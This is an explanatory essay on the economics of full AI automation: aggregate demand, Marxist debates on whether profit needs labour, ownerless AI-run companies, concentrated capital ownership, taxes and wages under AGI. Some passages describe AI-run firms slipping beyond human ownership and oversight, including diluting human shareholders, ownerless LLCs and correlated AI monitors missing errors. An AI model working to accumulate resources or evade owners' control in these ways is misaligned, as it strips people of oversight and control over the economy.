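In the model's basic version, the owners spend nothing on the industry's products. An extension lets them spend part of their profits, but even if they spent the whole $40 they saved, it would not replace the $72. The model still leaves out the spending that follows from the $60 firms pay for the AI, which goes to chip makers and power companies that pay staff, buy equipment and reward shareholders. If they and the owners spent everything they received on the industry's products, the shortfall would disappear, as in the example of the factory owner's coal and oil. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that its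 simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is, but leaving out this spending makes it look larger.

According to the paper, falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the clearest sign of the trap, but displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point, which would hardly affect total spending.

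The effect on unemployment also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for vacancies. The AI workers fill the vacancies even when they cost as much as a person, because they need no time to search for a job. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if customers buy little more when prices fall, but the increase is close to zero if they buy a lot more, because firms then create many more vacancies.

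*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model that includes investment but still produces a slump. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40 to 43 percent, and the owners' share of income rises with it. If output starts at 100, workers buy 60 of it and the other 40 goes to owners' consumption and new capital. After the change, workers receive and spend only 57 percent of output. If the other spending stays at 40, output must fall to about 93, where 40 is 43 percent of the total.

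Output falls by 7 percent, even though the economy could have produced 10 percent more in the long run. Investment does not fill the gap because firms expect to sell less, which cancels out the added incentive to buy more capable machines.

That result assumes the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. If the bank instead sets it to maintain full employment, Fornaro and Wolf's slump becomes a boom. Firms invest heavily at first while workers' consumption falls, much as Tugan-Baranovsky would have predicted, and workers later consume more than they did before. But real wages have to fall at first, and since employers rarely cut pay, this happens through higher prices. Later, weak spending by workers may mean full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Because of these limits, Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which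 would make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend.

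## Whether profit requires human labour

Some Marxists think that full automation would end capitalism even if governments solved the problem of demand and firms could sell everything they made. In their view, profit comes only from human labour. A commentary published on Counterfire, a British socialist website, points out that Marx's theory of crises is not about consumers running out of money. If these Marxists are right, an economy of fully automated firms would earn its owners no profit, and investment would stop before the economy became fully automated.

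### The labour theory of value

According to Marx's labour theory of value, the value of a good is the amount of labour people normally need to make it, including the labour that went into the materials and tools. Suppose a carpenter spends eight hours making a table, and uses up timber and tools that took four hours to produce. The table is worth 12 hours. Four of those were already in the timber and tools, and the carpenter's own work, which Marx calls living labour, adds the other eight. If the carpenter's wage buys goods that took five hours to make, the employer keeps the value of the other three. Marx calls this surplus value, and he thought the total profit in an economy equals its total surplus value.

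In Marx's theory, a robot carpenter would only pass on the value of the labour that went into building it. According to the economist Branko Milanovic in Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if firms employ almost nobody, there is almost no surplus value, however badly they pay the remaining workers. The rate of profit is then close to zero, and capitalists who expect to earn nothing will not invest. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel reached the same conclusion in the 1970s. Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* (1984) quotes him as calling full automation the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism.

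### Song's model

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, puts the argument into equations. Total surplus value is

(φ − w) × (1 − α) × L

where φ is the value a worker creates, w is the wage, α is the share of work that firms have automated and L is the total amount of work. The profit rate is this surplus divided by everything firms have laid out on older machines, AI and wages.

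In the model, AI gets cheaper and more capable over time, and firms automate faster once AI costs less than a worker. Song runs the model with made-up numbers. A worker creates 2.2 units of value for a wage of 1, and the older machines are worth 40. The total amount of work starts at 100 units and grows by about 1 percent each period.

| Share of work automated | Cost of AI per unit of work | Surplus value | Profit rate |
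|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.38 | 120 | 86% |
| 16% | 1.00 | 137 | 78% |
| 65% | 0.52 | 60 | 44% |
| 88% | 0.21 | 22 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.006 | 2.0 | 4.6% |
| 99.94% | almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.3% |

Surplus value rises at first because new work appears faster than firms automate it. Once automation overtakes the growth of new work, both surplus value and the profit rate fall toward zero. Lower wages would not raise the profit rate much. At 99 percent automation, it would be only about 9 percent even if the remaining workers were unpaid.

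Each firm nevertheless has a reason to automate. Suppose a firm spends $40 on machines and materials and $100 on wages, and sells its product for $260, which gives it the same 86 percent profit as in the first row. If it replaces its workers with AI that costs $50, its costs fall to $90 while the market price is still $260, so its profit rises from $120 to $170. But if every firm does the same, the labour theory implies that the product's price eventually falls to $90, the value that the machines, materials and AI pass on to it, and nobody makes a profit.

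Firms without workers can also keep making money as long as other firms employ people. *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* gives an example with two sectors. One uses up $100 of robots and materials and employs nobody. The other spends $20 on materials and $40 on wages, and its workers add $80 of new value, of which $40 is surplus. Investors move money to whichever sector earns more until both return 25 percent. The robot sector then sells its output for $125, and the other sector sells $100 worth of output for $75. On this theory, the robot sector's $25 profit comes from the other sector's workers.

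Song's result depends on the older machines staying worth 40 throughout, an assumption the labour theory gives little reason to accept. If a machine's value is the labour that went into it, machines made by other machines should lose their value too. Suppose firms have automated 99 of the original 100 units of work, AI costs almost nothing, and the older machines have lost 99 percent of their value. Surplus value is 1.2, but the capital is now worth only 1.4, so the profit rate is back at 86 percent. With full automation, surplus and capital would both be worth zero, so the profit rate would be undefined.

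### Profit without workers

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev (1868–1913) had already attacked the theory in 1898 by imagining an economy in which machines do everything. The argument appeared in the first of the essays that HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev, 1868-1913* lists as his major work. He argued that if machines can produce more machines than they use up, their owners can make a profit without employing anyone, and the rate of profit depends on how productive the machines are. The loop of robots and steel that returned 30 percent a year is such an economy.

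Economists rediscovered Dmitriev in the 1960s, and the argument came up again in the 1980s over Japanese robots. Morris-Suzuki accepted Mandel's view that capitalism could not survive total automation, but thought it could survive automated factories. Once a robot can run on software, a firm can buy workers' knowledge separately from the workers. The firm pays programmers once and can use their software in any number of products, so each product contains less and less of their labour, and profits dwindle as rivals adopt the same technique. The firm therefore has to keep paying people to invent new products and methods. She thought this could sustain profits for a fairly long time, but only until software could write software.

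Steedman (1985), in a reply also called *Robots and Capitalism*, argued that firms would not need this refuge. His example is an economy with three industries, which make software, hardware and a consumer good. All the software and hardware wears out within a year. Suppose the consumer good is a tonne of bread that sells for $1,000. With full automation, the prices that give every industry the same return are about $115 for a unit of software and $322 for a unit of hardware:

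| Industry | What it uses up | Cost | What it makes | Sales | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 software, 1 hardware | $437 | 5 software | $576 | 32% |
| Hardware | 3 software, 5 hardware | $1,955 | 8 hardware | $2,576 | 32% |
| Bread | 1 software, 2 hardware | $759 | 1 tonne of bread | $1,000 | 32% |

The economy uses up five units of software and eight of hardware, and produces the same amounts again. It also produces a tonne of bread worth $1,000, which is the owners' profit on about $3,150 of capital. Nobody has done any work, so there is no surplus value.

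Steedman compares this with an earlier stage when the software industry still employs people and pays them half the bread. Surplus value is then the other half, and the profit rate is 13.3 percent. Replacing these last workers reduces surplus value to zero and raises the profit rate to 31.7 percent. Steedman concludes that full automation exposes a limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

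Like the robot loop, Steedman's economy makes a profit only because its machines produce more than they use up. The labour theory plays no part in explaining this.

Competition among the owners would not push the return down to zero in Steedman's example, because a newcomer has to buy software and hardware at the same prices as everyone else, and doubling every industry doubles output without lowering the return. In a real economy, shortages of land or minerals might lower the return, but in Ramsey's model households stop adding capital before it reaches zero.

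### What Marxists reply

The Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2018) calls Dmitriev's example irrelevant because it confuses use value, which is what a thing is good for, with exchange value, which is what it earns when sold. Robots can produce any amount of use value, but Roberts argues that capitalists need exchange value. His objection works against an argument that treats the bread itself as profit, but Steedman also gives the bread a price and shows that every industry can cover its costs at that price with money left over.

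Roberts therefore needs a reason why goods made without labour would have no price. In a 2007 mailing-list exchange, *book review of Kliman's book*, one contributor suggests that such goods would be free because labour is "the only real social cost". But in Steedman's economy, an owner who gave away a unit of hardware would have less left to make bread with. Other people would pay for it because they could use it to make bread too. It would be free only if there were more of it than anyone could use.

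In another reply, Fred Moseley accepts that goods would have prices but argues that the prices would keep falling. His comment on Kliman's *All Value-Form, No Value-Substance* is part of a long dispute between the two Marxist economists. Suppose an automated farm sows 100 tonnes of grain, worth $100 a tonne, and harvests 125. On Moseley's account, no new value is created, so the harvest is worth the same $10,000 as the seed and the price drops to $80 a tonne. The farm makes no profit in money. If it sows the whole harvest, the price drops to $64 the following year. Moseley concludes that such an economy "has no long-run".

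But if all prices fall like this, the owner's $10,000 buys 25 percent more at the end of the year than at the start. Holding cash then brings the same gain as growing grain, so owners might hoard money instead of sowing, and cause the kind of slump that Keynes and Kalecki described. A central bank could try to prevent this by issuing enough money to keep grain at $100 a tonne. The same harvest, grown by the same robots, would then sell for $12,500, and the accounts would show a profit of 25 percent.

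Moseley also doubts that full automation would ever arrive, because falling profit rates would cause a depression first. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* gives a different reason: displaced workers become so cheap to hire that firms lose interest in expensive robots.

Moseley's prediction can be tested before full automation. Morris-Suzuki reports that Japan went from about 3,000 robots in 1978 to more than 19,000 in 1982, while the profit rate of its companies stayed between 5 and 6 percent. She did not think this refuted Mandel, since the period was short. Japanese manufacturers employed about 3 percent more people in 1982 than in the mid-1970s, so living labour had not begun to disappear. A better test would need an economy in which people worked far fewer hours while the capital stock kept growing.

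### Whether AI could count as labour

Some Marxists keep the link between labour and profit but ask whether the labour has to be human. The best-known example is *Inhuman Power* (2019) by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. Most of the book is about existing AI, which they expect to become a basic condition of doing business, as railways and electricity did. The third chapter is about AI with human-like general abilities. According to Mario Khreiche's *Book Review*, they challenge Marx's assumption that only humans are creative, drawing on research about animals and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that such AI might make humanity "outdated hardware" for capital.

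Dyer-Witheford explains the reasoning in an interview with Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*. The most advanced machinery Marx knew was the steam-driven factory, which still employed many workers. He could therefore think of machines as "dead labor", the product of past work, which living workers have to set in motion. Dyer-Witheford thinks AI might erase the distinction between dead and living labor. He expects capital to gradually push people out of production, reversing the process that once drove them off the land and into factories.

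Counting AI as labour changes Song's result. Suppose each of the original 100 units of work still creates 2.2 units of value when AI does it, at a cost of 0.5. With full automation, surplus value is then 170 instead of zero, and the profit rate is 189 percent. The machines and goods are the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether AI's work counts as a source of new value.

Marxists who deny that AI creates value disagree about why. In Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright argues that humans have unique causal powers that even intelligent machines lack. That makes Marx's theory of value depend on what AI turns out to be able to do. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that Wright misrepresents Marx, for whom value is an economic concept and not a special human ability. On that view,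 AI could outperform people at everything and still create no value, because value is about how people work for one another in a market economy.

### A prediction or a definition

This defence means that nothing AI does could refute the theory, but it also makes the theory less useful for predicting profits. If "value" means human labour by definition, a fully automated economy produces none, yet its owners could still earn money, as Steedman's owners do when they earn 32 percent. Other definitions of value have the same limitation. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes defining value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish. This may be a good way to judge an economy, but Ruan keeps price and profit separate from value.

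The word "capitalism" causes a similar problem. *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* argues that a labour-free economy could not be capitalist, because people would no longer sell their capacity to work. This is correct if capitalism requires most people to work for wages. But private owners could still hold the machines, sell in markets and live on the profits. In Steedman's example, the workers receive half of the bread before automation and the owners receive all of it afterwards.

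## Who would own AI-run firms and receive their income

People could live well in Steedman's fully automated economy without working if they owned the machines. A retired dentist with an index fund is already in this position. She would keep receiving dividends even if machines replaced every working dentist and every manager at the companies in the fund.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander suggested that humans would always be the "stockholders of last resort". A robot company may belong to another robot company, which belongs to an automated fund, but people must have financed the first firm, so anyone who follows the chain of owners far enough should reach a person. He was unsure about this and added "is this right?" in brackets.

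He is right about where the money first came from, but that doesn't settle who receives the income now. Owners sell their shares, give them away or lose them in bankruptcies. Most of these transfers only lengthen the chain of ownership, since a fund that buys the dentist's shares has investors of its own. But the chain can also end at an organization that nobody owns, such as the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. People still run that foundation and spend its income on things like medical research, whereas a company with neither owners nor human managers would not have even that human control.

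### Companies without owners

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that anyone can create such a company. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a type of business whose owners, called members, are not personally responsible for its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
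2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its internal rulebook, under which it does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but it now has no members.

The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let the company survive the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules provide for an LLC temporarily having no members. New York does set a default time limit for finding a new member, but Virginia does not.

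A founder worried about the time limit could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then resign from both. The founder could also keep human members who have no practical control over the company. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to join a company that needs 990 votes to change any decision, and paying 20 of them a little more to always vote no. Only one state would have to accept these arrangements, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it registered.

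LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that AI-run companies could exist without owners and finds this alarming. Software can't be imprisoned, so LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime. LoPucki concludes that governments would find it virtually impossible to regulate who or what controls a company, because states compete for registration fees, companies can easily move their registration, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to address the last problem in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

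Governments have more power over property that can't move. A software company can register abroad within days, but the government where a steel mill stands can refuse to let an ownerless company hold the land. Alexander's example of a firm beyond regulation is a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who runs its code, but he noted that the government could still arrest the drivers and passengers.

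Founders also have a financial reason not to use Bayern's method, because resigning from a profitable AI-run firm would mean giving up all its income. Those who do it are likely to be philanthropists, criminals or people who believe that software should be free. But a few such founders might be enough, because a program that controls one company can set up others, and a firm that pays no dividends can reinvest everything. Over many decades, reinvesting everything gives the firm the same advantage that Ash had over Birch.

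Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee to the list and counts bills in twelve states in total. It argues that these laws are premature and that personhood might make AI agents safer, by giving them something to lose, or help them accumulate resources and power. Such a law may not stop Bayern's founder, because the legal person is the company, not the program.

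A bill before the Ohio Legislature would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. It would also bar AI from owning property, and would treat anything an AI held as belonging to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. The ultimate owner would then be a person or an ordinary company, at least for companies registered in Ohio.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may allow a new type of firm that an AI agent would run under state supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal, which came from Delaware's secretary of state and the head of an AI company. The firm could own property and be sued in its own name. It would still need one member, but the member could be a corporation, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a person is behind the firm.

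Some owners may want the income from an AI-run firm without the risks. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca on who pays when such a firm causes harm. Since AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split a business into many companies that each hold too little money to compensate their victims. Many of these companies may also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood altogether and recommend that natural persons stay in control.

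### Owners who cannot supervise or keep what they own

A shareholder can vote out the directors, sue them or sell the shares, but these powers help only if the shareholder notices something is wrong. Most people with an index fund never check. They rely on auditors, journalists, large investors and courts, which works fairly well as long as all of them can understand what managers do. If AI managers made thousands of decisions an hour, people would need other AI systems to check them. If those systems were copies of the same model as the managers, they might miss the same mistakes, as happened in Anthropic's shop with the AI shopkeeper Claudius and its AI chief executive.

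Alexander worried that small errors could add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people who ultimately own it, and each layer's goals differ slightly from the next one's, the mine may end up doing something that no person wants. Profit could shrink in the same way. If each layer kept 1 percent of the profit it received, 37 percent would reach the owners. If each kept 5 percent, less than 1 percent would.

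Managers can also dilute the owners by issuing new shares. This does no harm if the buyers pay a fair price. But suppose an AI-run firm belongs entirely to one family, and every year its managers issue new shares equal to 5 percent of the existing ones and sell them to other AI-run firms for almost nothing. The family owns 38 percent after 20 years and 9 percent after 50. If the firm's value grows by 20 percent a year, the value of the family's stake still grows by 14 percent a year, so they may not complain until they have lost control.

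Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero without anyone breaking a rule. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he cites an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, which existing owners are slow to recognise and buy. A Victorian family that kept all its money in canals, for example, would have missed the railways. AI systems would usually know about new kinds of capital before people did. But for the human share to fall this far, AI systems must be able to own the new capital or control companies that nobody owns. If the law prevents both, the new capital will still belong to people, though perhaps to very few of them.

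Property also lasts only as long as a government protects it. More than a million French savers had lent money to the Russian state and its railways before 1917. They still held their certificates after the revolution, but the Bolsheviks refused to pay. Human shareholders of AI-run firms would be similarly exposed if they lost their political influence.

### Why capital might matter more

The blogger L Rudolf L argues that money will matter more once AI can do all the work, although some people expect it to stop mattering. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent, because talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many of them care about something other than pay. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. Elon Musk started SpaceX two years later with much less funding, and it has far outperformed Blue Origin with a workforce of similar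 size.

AI removes most of these difficulties. Anyone who can pay for the computers can run another copy of a brilliant program, without needing an inspiring mission to recruit it. An investment fund could use its money to create hundreds of AI-run start-ups without having to find a founder for any of them. People with money could therefore achieve more with it, while people without money would lose their main way of getting rich or changing anything.

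Rudolf does not think this has to mean poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving away 1 percent of it would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would not take long. He is more worried about a society in which everyone is comfortable but nobody can rise, because the families who had capital when AI arrived keep their lead forever.

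Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion starting from the work of the economist Thomas Piketty. He claimed that inequality tends to grow until something like a war interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital such as hammers loses value when there aren't enough workers to use it. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it therefore fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this, finding that American firms can't easily replace labour with capital.

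Machines that can work without people would end this correction. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's (2019) theory, automation increases inequality by raising the return on wealth as well as by changing wages. Trammell and Patel argue that with full automation, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have caught up with rich ones mainly by making better use of low-wage workers.

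### Two households

In a hypothetical economy with two households, the Riveras earn $60,000 in wages and own no capital, and the Holts receive $40,000 from capital and don't work. The table shows what happens if the labour share falls while total income grows. The last column shows what the Riveras would receive if they owned a tenth of the capital.

| Labour share | Total income | Riveras | Holts | Riveras with a tenth of the capital |
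|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $64,000 |
| 40% | $150,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $69,000 |
| 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $84,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $145,000 |

The Riveras' wages hold up as long as total income grows as fast as the labour share shrinks. If total income were only $150,000 when the labour share was 20 percent, they would earn $30,000. Even in the table, their wages fall from 60 percent of total income to 5 percent. Owning a tenth of the capital makes little difference at first, but by the last row it brings in nearly twice as much as their work.

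They also have to keep their share of the capital. If capital earns 10 percent a year and the Riveras spend all their dividends while the Holts reinvest 70 percent of theirs, the Riveras' share falls from 10 percent to 1.4 percent in 30 years. Their dividends stay the same in dollars, while the Holts' increase more than sevenfold.

### Who owns capital now

Many American households are closer to the Riveras than to the Holts. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Among households, publicly traded shares were divided as follows in 2023:

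| Households, by wealth | Portion of public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Share ownership is somewhat broader when it includes shares in workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. In its 2022 survey, about 54 percent of families had a retirement account, and the median balance among them was about $87,000. A 4 percent return on that balance is about $3,500 a year, so returns would have to rise enormously to replace a salary. Social Security offers less protection than it seems to, because most of its money comes from a tax on wages.

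The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that AI will make an ordinary house much more valuable, since a house can't help to build robots or run a data centre. Small savers also can't invest in most young companies, which are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

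The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

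### What other economists reply

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would end up with all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* he points out that labour's share of income can fall from 60 percent to 30 percent without approaching zero. For capital to receive everything, either people must have no advantage in any task, or capital must grow faster than labour forever. In the second case, investors would have to earn enough on each new machine to cover wear, obsolescence and the return they require for waiting, however many machines already existed.

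Rapid progress makes this harder because it also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price a year. Once the return drops below that, accumulation stops, as in Ramsey's model, and the labour share settles above zero. That would be better for the Riveras than Trammell and Patel's outcome, but if the labour share fell to 30 percent, their part of total income would still halve.

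Albrecht also objects to taxing capital, which Trammell and Patel consider essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax. With a 50 percent tax on capital income, a machine must earn 8 percent before tax, so firms stop buying machines that would earn 5 or 6 percent. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages fall, while savers still get their 4 percent. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

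This objection applies while firms still need workers. After full automation, there are few wages left for the tax to reduce, but it still slows growth. In the economy where capital always earns 10 percent and households want a 3 percent return for delaying spending, a 50 percent tax would cut growth from about 7 percent a year to 2. After 15 years, the untaxed economy would be twice as large as the taxed one. Trammell and Patel accept that this cost is high but think limiting inequality is worth it.

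*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds, in its model, that workers who can vote for a partial basic income do best in the long run if the government taxes capital more heavily than labour. During the transition, they do better with lower taxes on capital and smaller payments. Even the best policy for workers raises their welfare by only 0.7 percent.

### Taxing the income

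Even governments that aren't concerned about inequality may have to tax something other than work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that rich countries get most of their revenue from taxing labour income, which could shrink just when more people need help.

American tax law currently favours machines over workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that labour is taxed at about 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent, and conclude that the tax code has encouraged too much automation. A proposal described in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026) would equalise the two rates and add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would raise the sales tax when AI put people out of work and could turn it into a subsidy when AI didn't. That body would have to decide which job losses AI had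 caused, which economists already disagree about.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel objects that AI taxes would raise too little and drive development abroad. He calculates that even a 100 percent rate would not cover the current federal deficit. This is a good argument against relying on such a tax now, but the tax would raise much more in an economy where AI did most of the work.

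However, the threat of relocation may become more serious. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at 100 percent this would take less than a year. Robot factories also would not need to stay near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space.

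Land can't be moved abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn such a small part of all income that even taking all of it would leave most capital income untaxed. A consumption tax would tax the Holts whenever they spent their money, and wouldn't discourage saving if the rate stayed the same. But it would collect very little from owners who reinvested nearly everything, so it wouldn't stop their share of capital from growing.

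### Spreading the ownership

Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave nearly everyone a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of businessmen built up large stakes. After full automation, a family that sold its shares would have no wages to buy them back with. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, and force the richest to spend more of theirs.

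They also propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than a yearly wealth tax would, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. Governments could also help small investors by making it easier for them to pool their money or by pushing fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

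Wider ownership might also be good for the economy as a whole. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models households that lose wages to automation but may receive part of the income from it as owners. Consumption and the capital stock fall in a scenario with concentrated ownership and rise in one with broad ownership. The broad-ownership scenario also assumes more productive AI and longer-lasting equipment, so ownership explains only part of the difference. Bayraktar estimates from American data that the United States is near the boundary between the two scenarios.

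Citizens can't sell their shares if a public fund holds them. Norway's fund, which the government built from oil revenue, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people. Alaska's smaller oil fund has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. But residents have no shares of their own, so the payment depends on the state's politicians. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap.

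## What human work would pay if AI could do all of it

People who own no capital and get nothing from a public fund would have to live on their wages. They could probably still find paid work even if AI were better than people at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. But comparative advantage doesn't determine the wage, which could be higher than what people earn now or too low to buy food.

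### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour, an AI system running on one rented server can design 20 leaflets or check 100 invoices, while Mia, a clerk, can design one leaflet or check 10 invoices. The AI is 20 times as fast as Mia at leaflets but only 10 times as fast at invoices.

A printing firm has 500 invoices to check in a ten-hour day and can sell every leaflet it designs. If the AI works alone, it spends five hours on the invoices and designs 100 leaflets in the other five. If Mia joins and designs leaflets too, the firm produces 110. If she checks invoices instead, she checks 100, which frees an hour of the AI's time, and the firm produces 120. Mia has a comparative advantage in invoices because she gives up a tenth of a leaflet for each one she checks, while the AI gives up a fifth.

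Each hour Mia works saves the firm six minutes of server time. If the server costs $200 an hour, her hour is worth $20, and firms that compete for clerks will pay about that. If the server costs $20 an hour, her hour is worth only $2, even though her comparative advantage is the same. That advantage guarantees only that she does at least as well working for the firm as she would designing and selling one leaflet an hour on her own.

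Matthew Barnett notes in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that anyone can find a job if they will accept an arbitrarily low wage. Even the optimistic essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people will earn enough to eat.

The principle also ignores the cost of employing someone. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that future firms might organise their work around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people, which would make including a person slow and risky. Trammell agreed that a person might lower the speed or quality of the finished product. If supervising Mia costs $3 an hour and her work is worth $2, the firm would lose money by employing her even if she worked for free.

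### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what wages would be in a whole economy like this. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do any economically useful work with a finite amount of compute, which includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. Some work may take too much compute to be worth automating. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

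In the model, people and compute can both do any kind of work:

work done = L + Q/α

Here L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute used on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's work.

Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics, can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows.

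AI ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, just as it checks most of the printing firm's invoices, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some of these tasks to people. This is because the amount of compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If AI designed houses and people built them, a thousand times as much compute would produce a thousand times as many designs for the same number of houses. At some point, compute becomes more useful on the building site. Once AI does part of a task, its cost determines what people can earn from that task.

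If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is what a unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more compute made workers more productive. Now it just adds to what they produce.

Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each one takes 20 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 an hour. Replacing all of them would take 2,000 units, so H is 2,000. With 2,000 units of compute, the economy produces $4,000 an hour and workers receive half. With 198,000 units, it produces $200,000 an hour and workers receive 1 percent. Each worker earns $20 an hour in both cases, but the labour share falls toward zero as the economy grows.

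This limit also applies to supplementary work. If replacing an hour of a portrait painter's work would take $20 of compute, a painter could keep the work by charging $12 an hour but not by charging $25. People keep such work because they cost less than the compute, so it can't be a source of ever-rising wages.

The paper's title describes what happens if people stop working. If half the workers left, output would fall by 25 percent in the smaller economy in the example and by 0.5 percent in the larger one. People could therefore all have jobs and still be redundant as workers, in the sense that output would barely fall if they left.

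*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes Restrepo's paper sound more definite than it is. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may turn out to be supplementary and may never be automated. The article also gives 10¹⁸ operations a second as the capacity of all human brains combined, but in the paper this is the upper estimate for a single brain, so computers are further behind than the article suggests. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as a brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would take about eight years to reach one virtual researcher for each of the world's 8 billion people.

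### Why average wages might not fall

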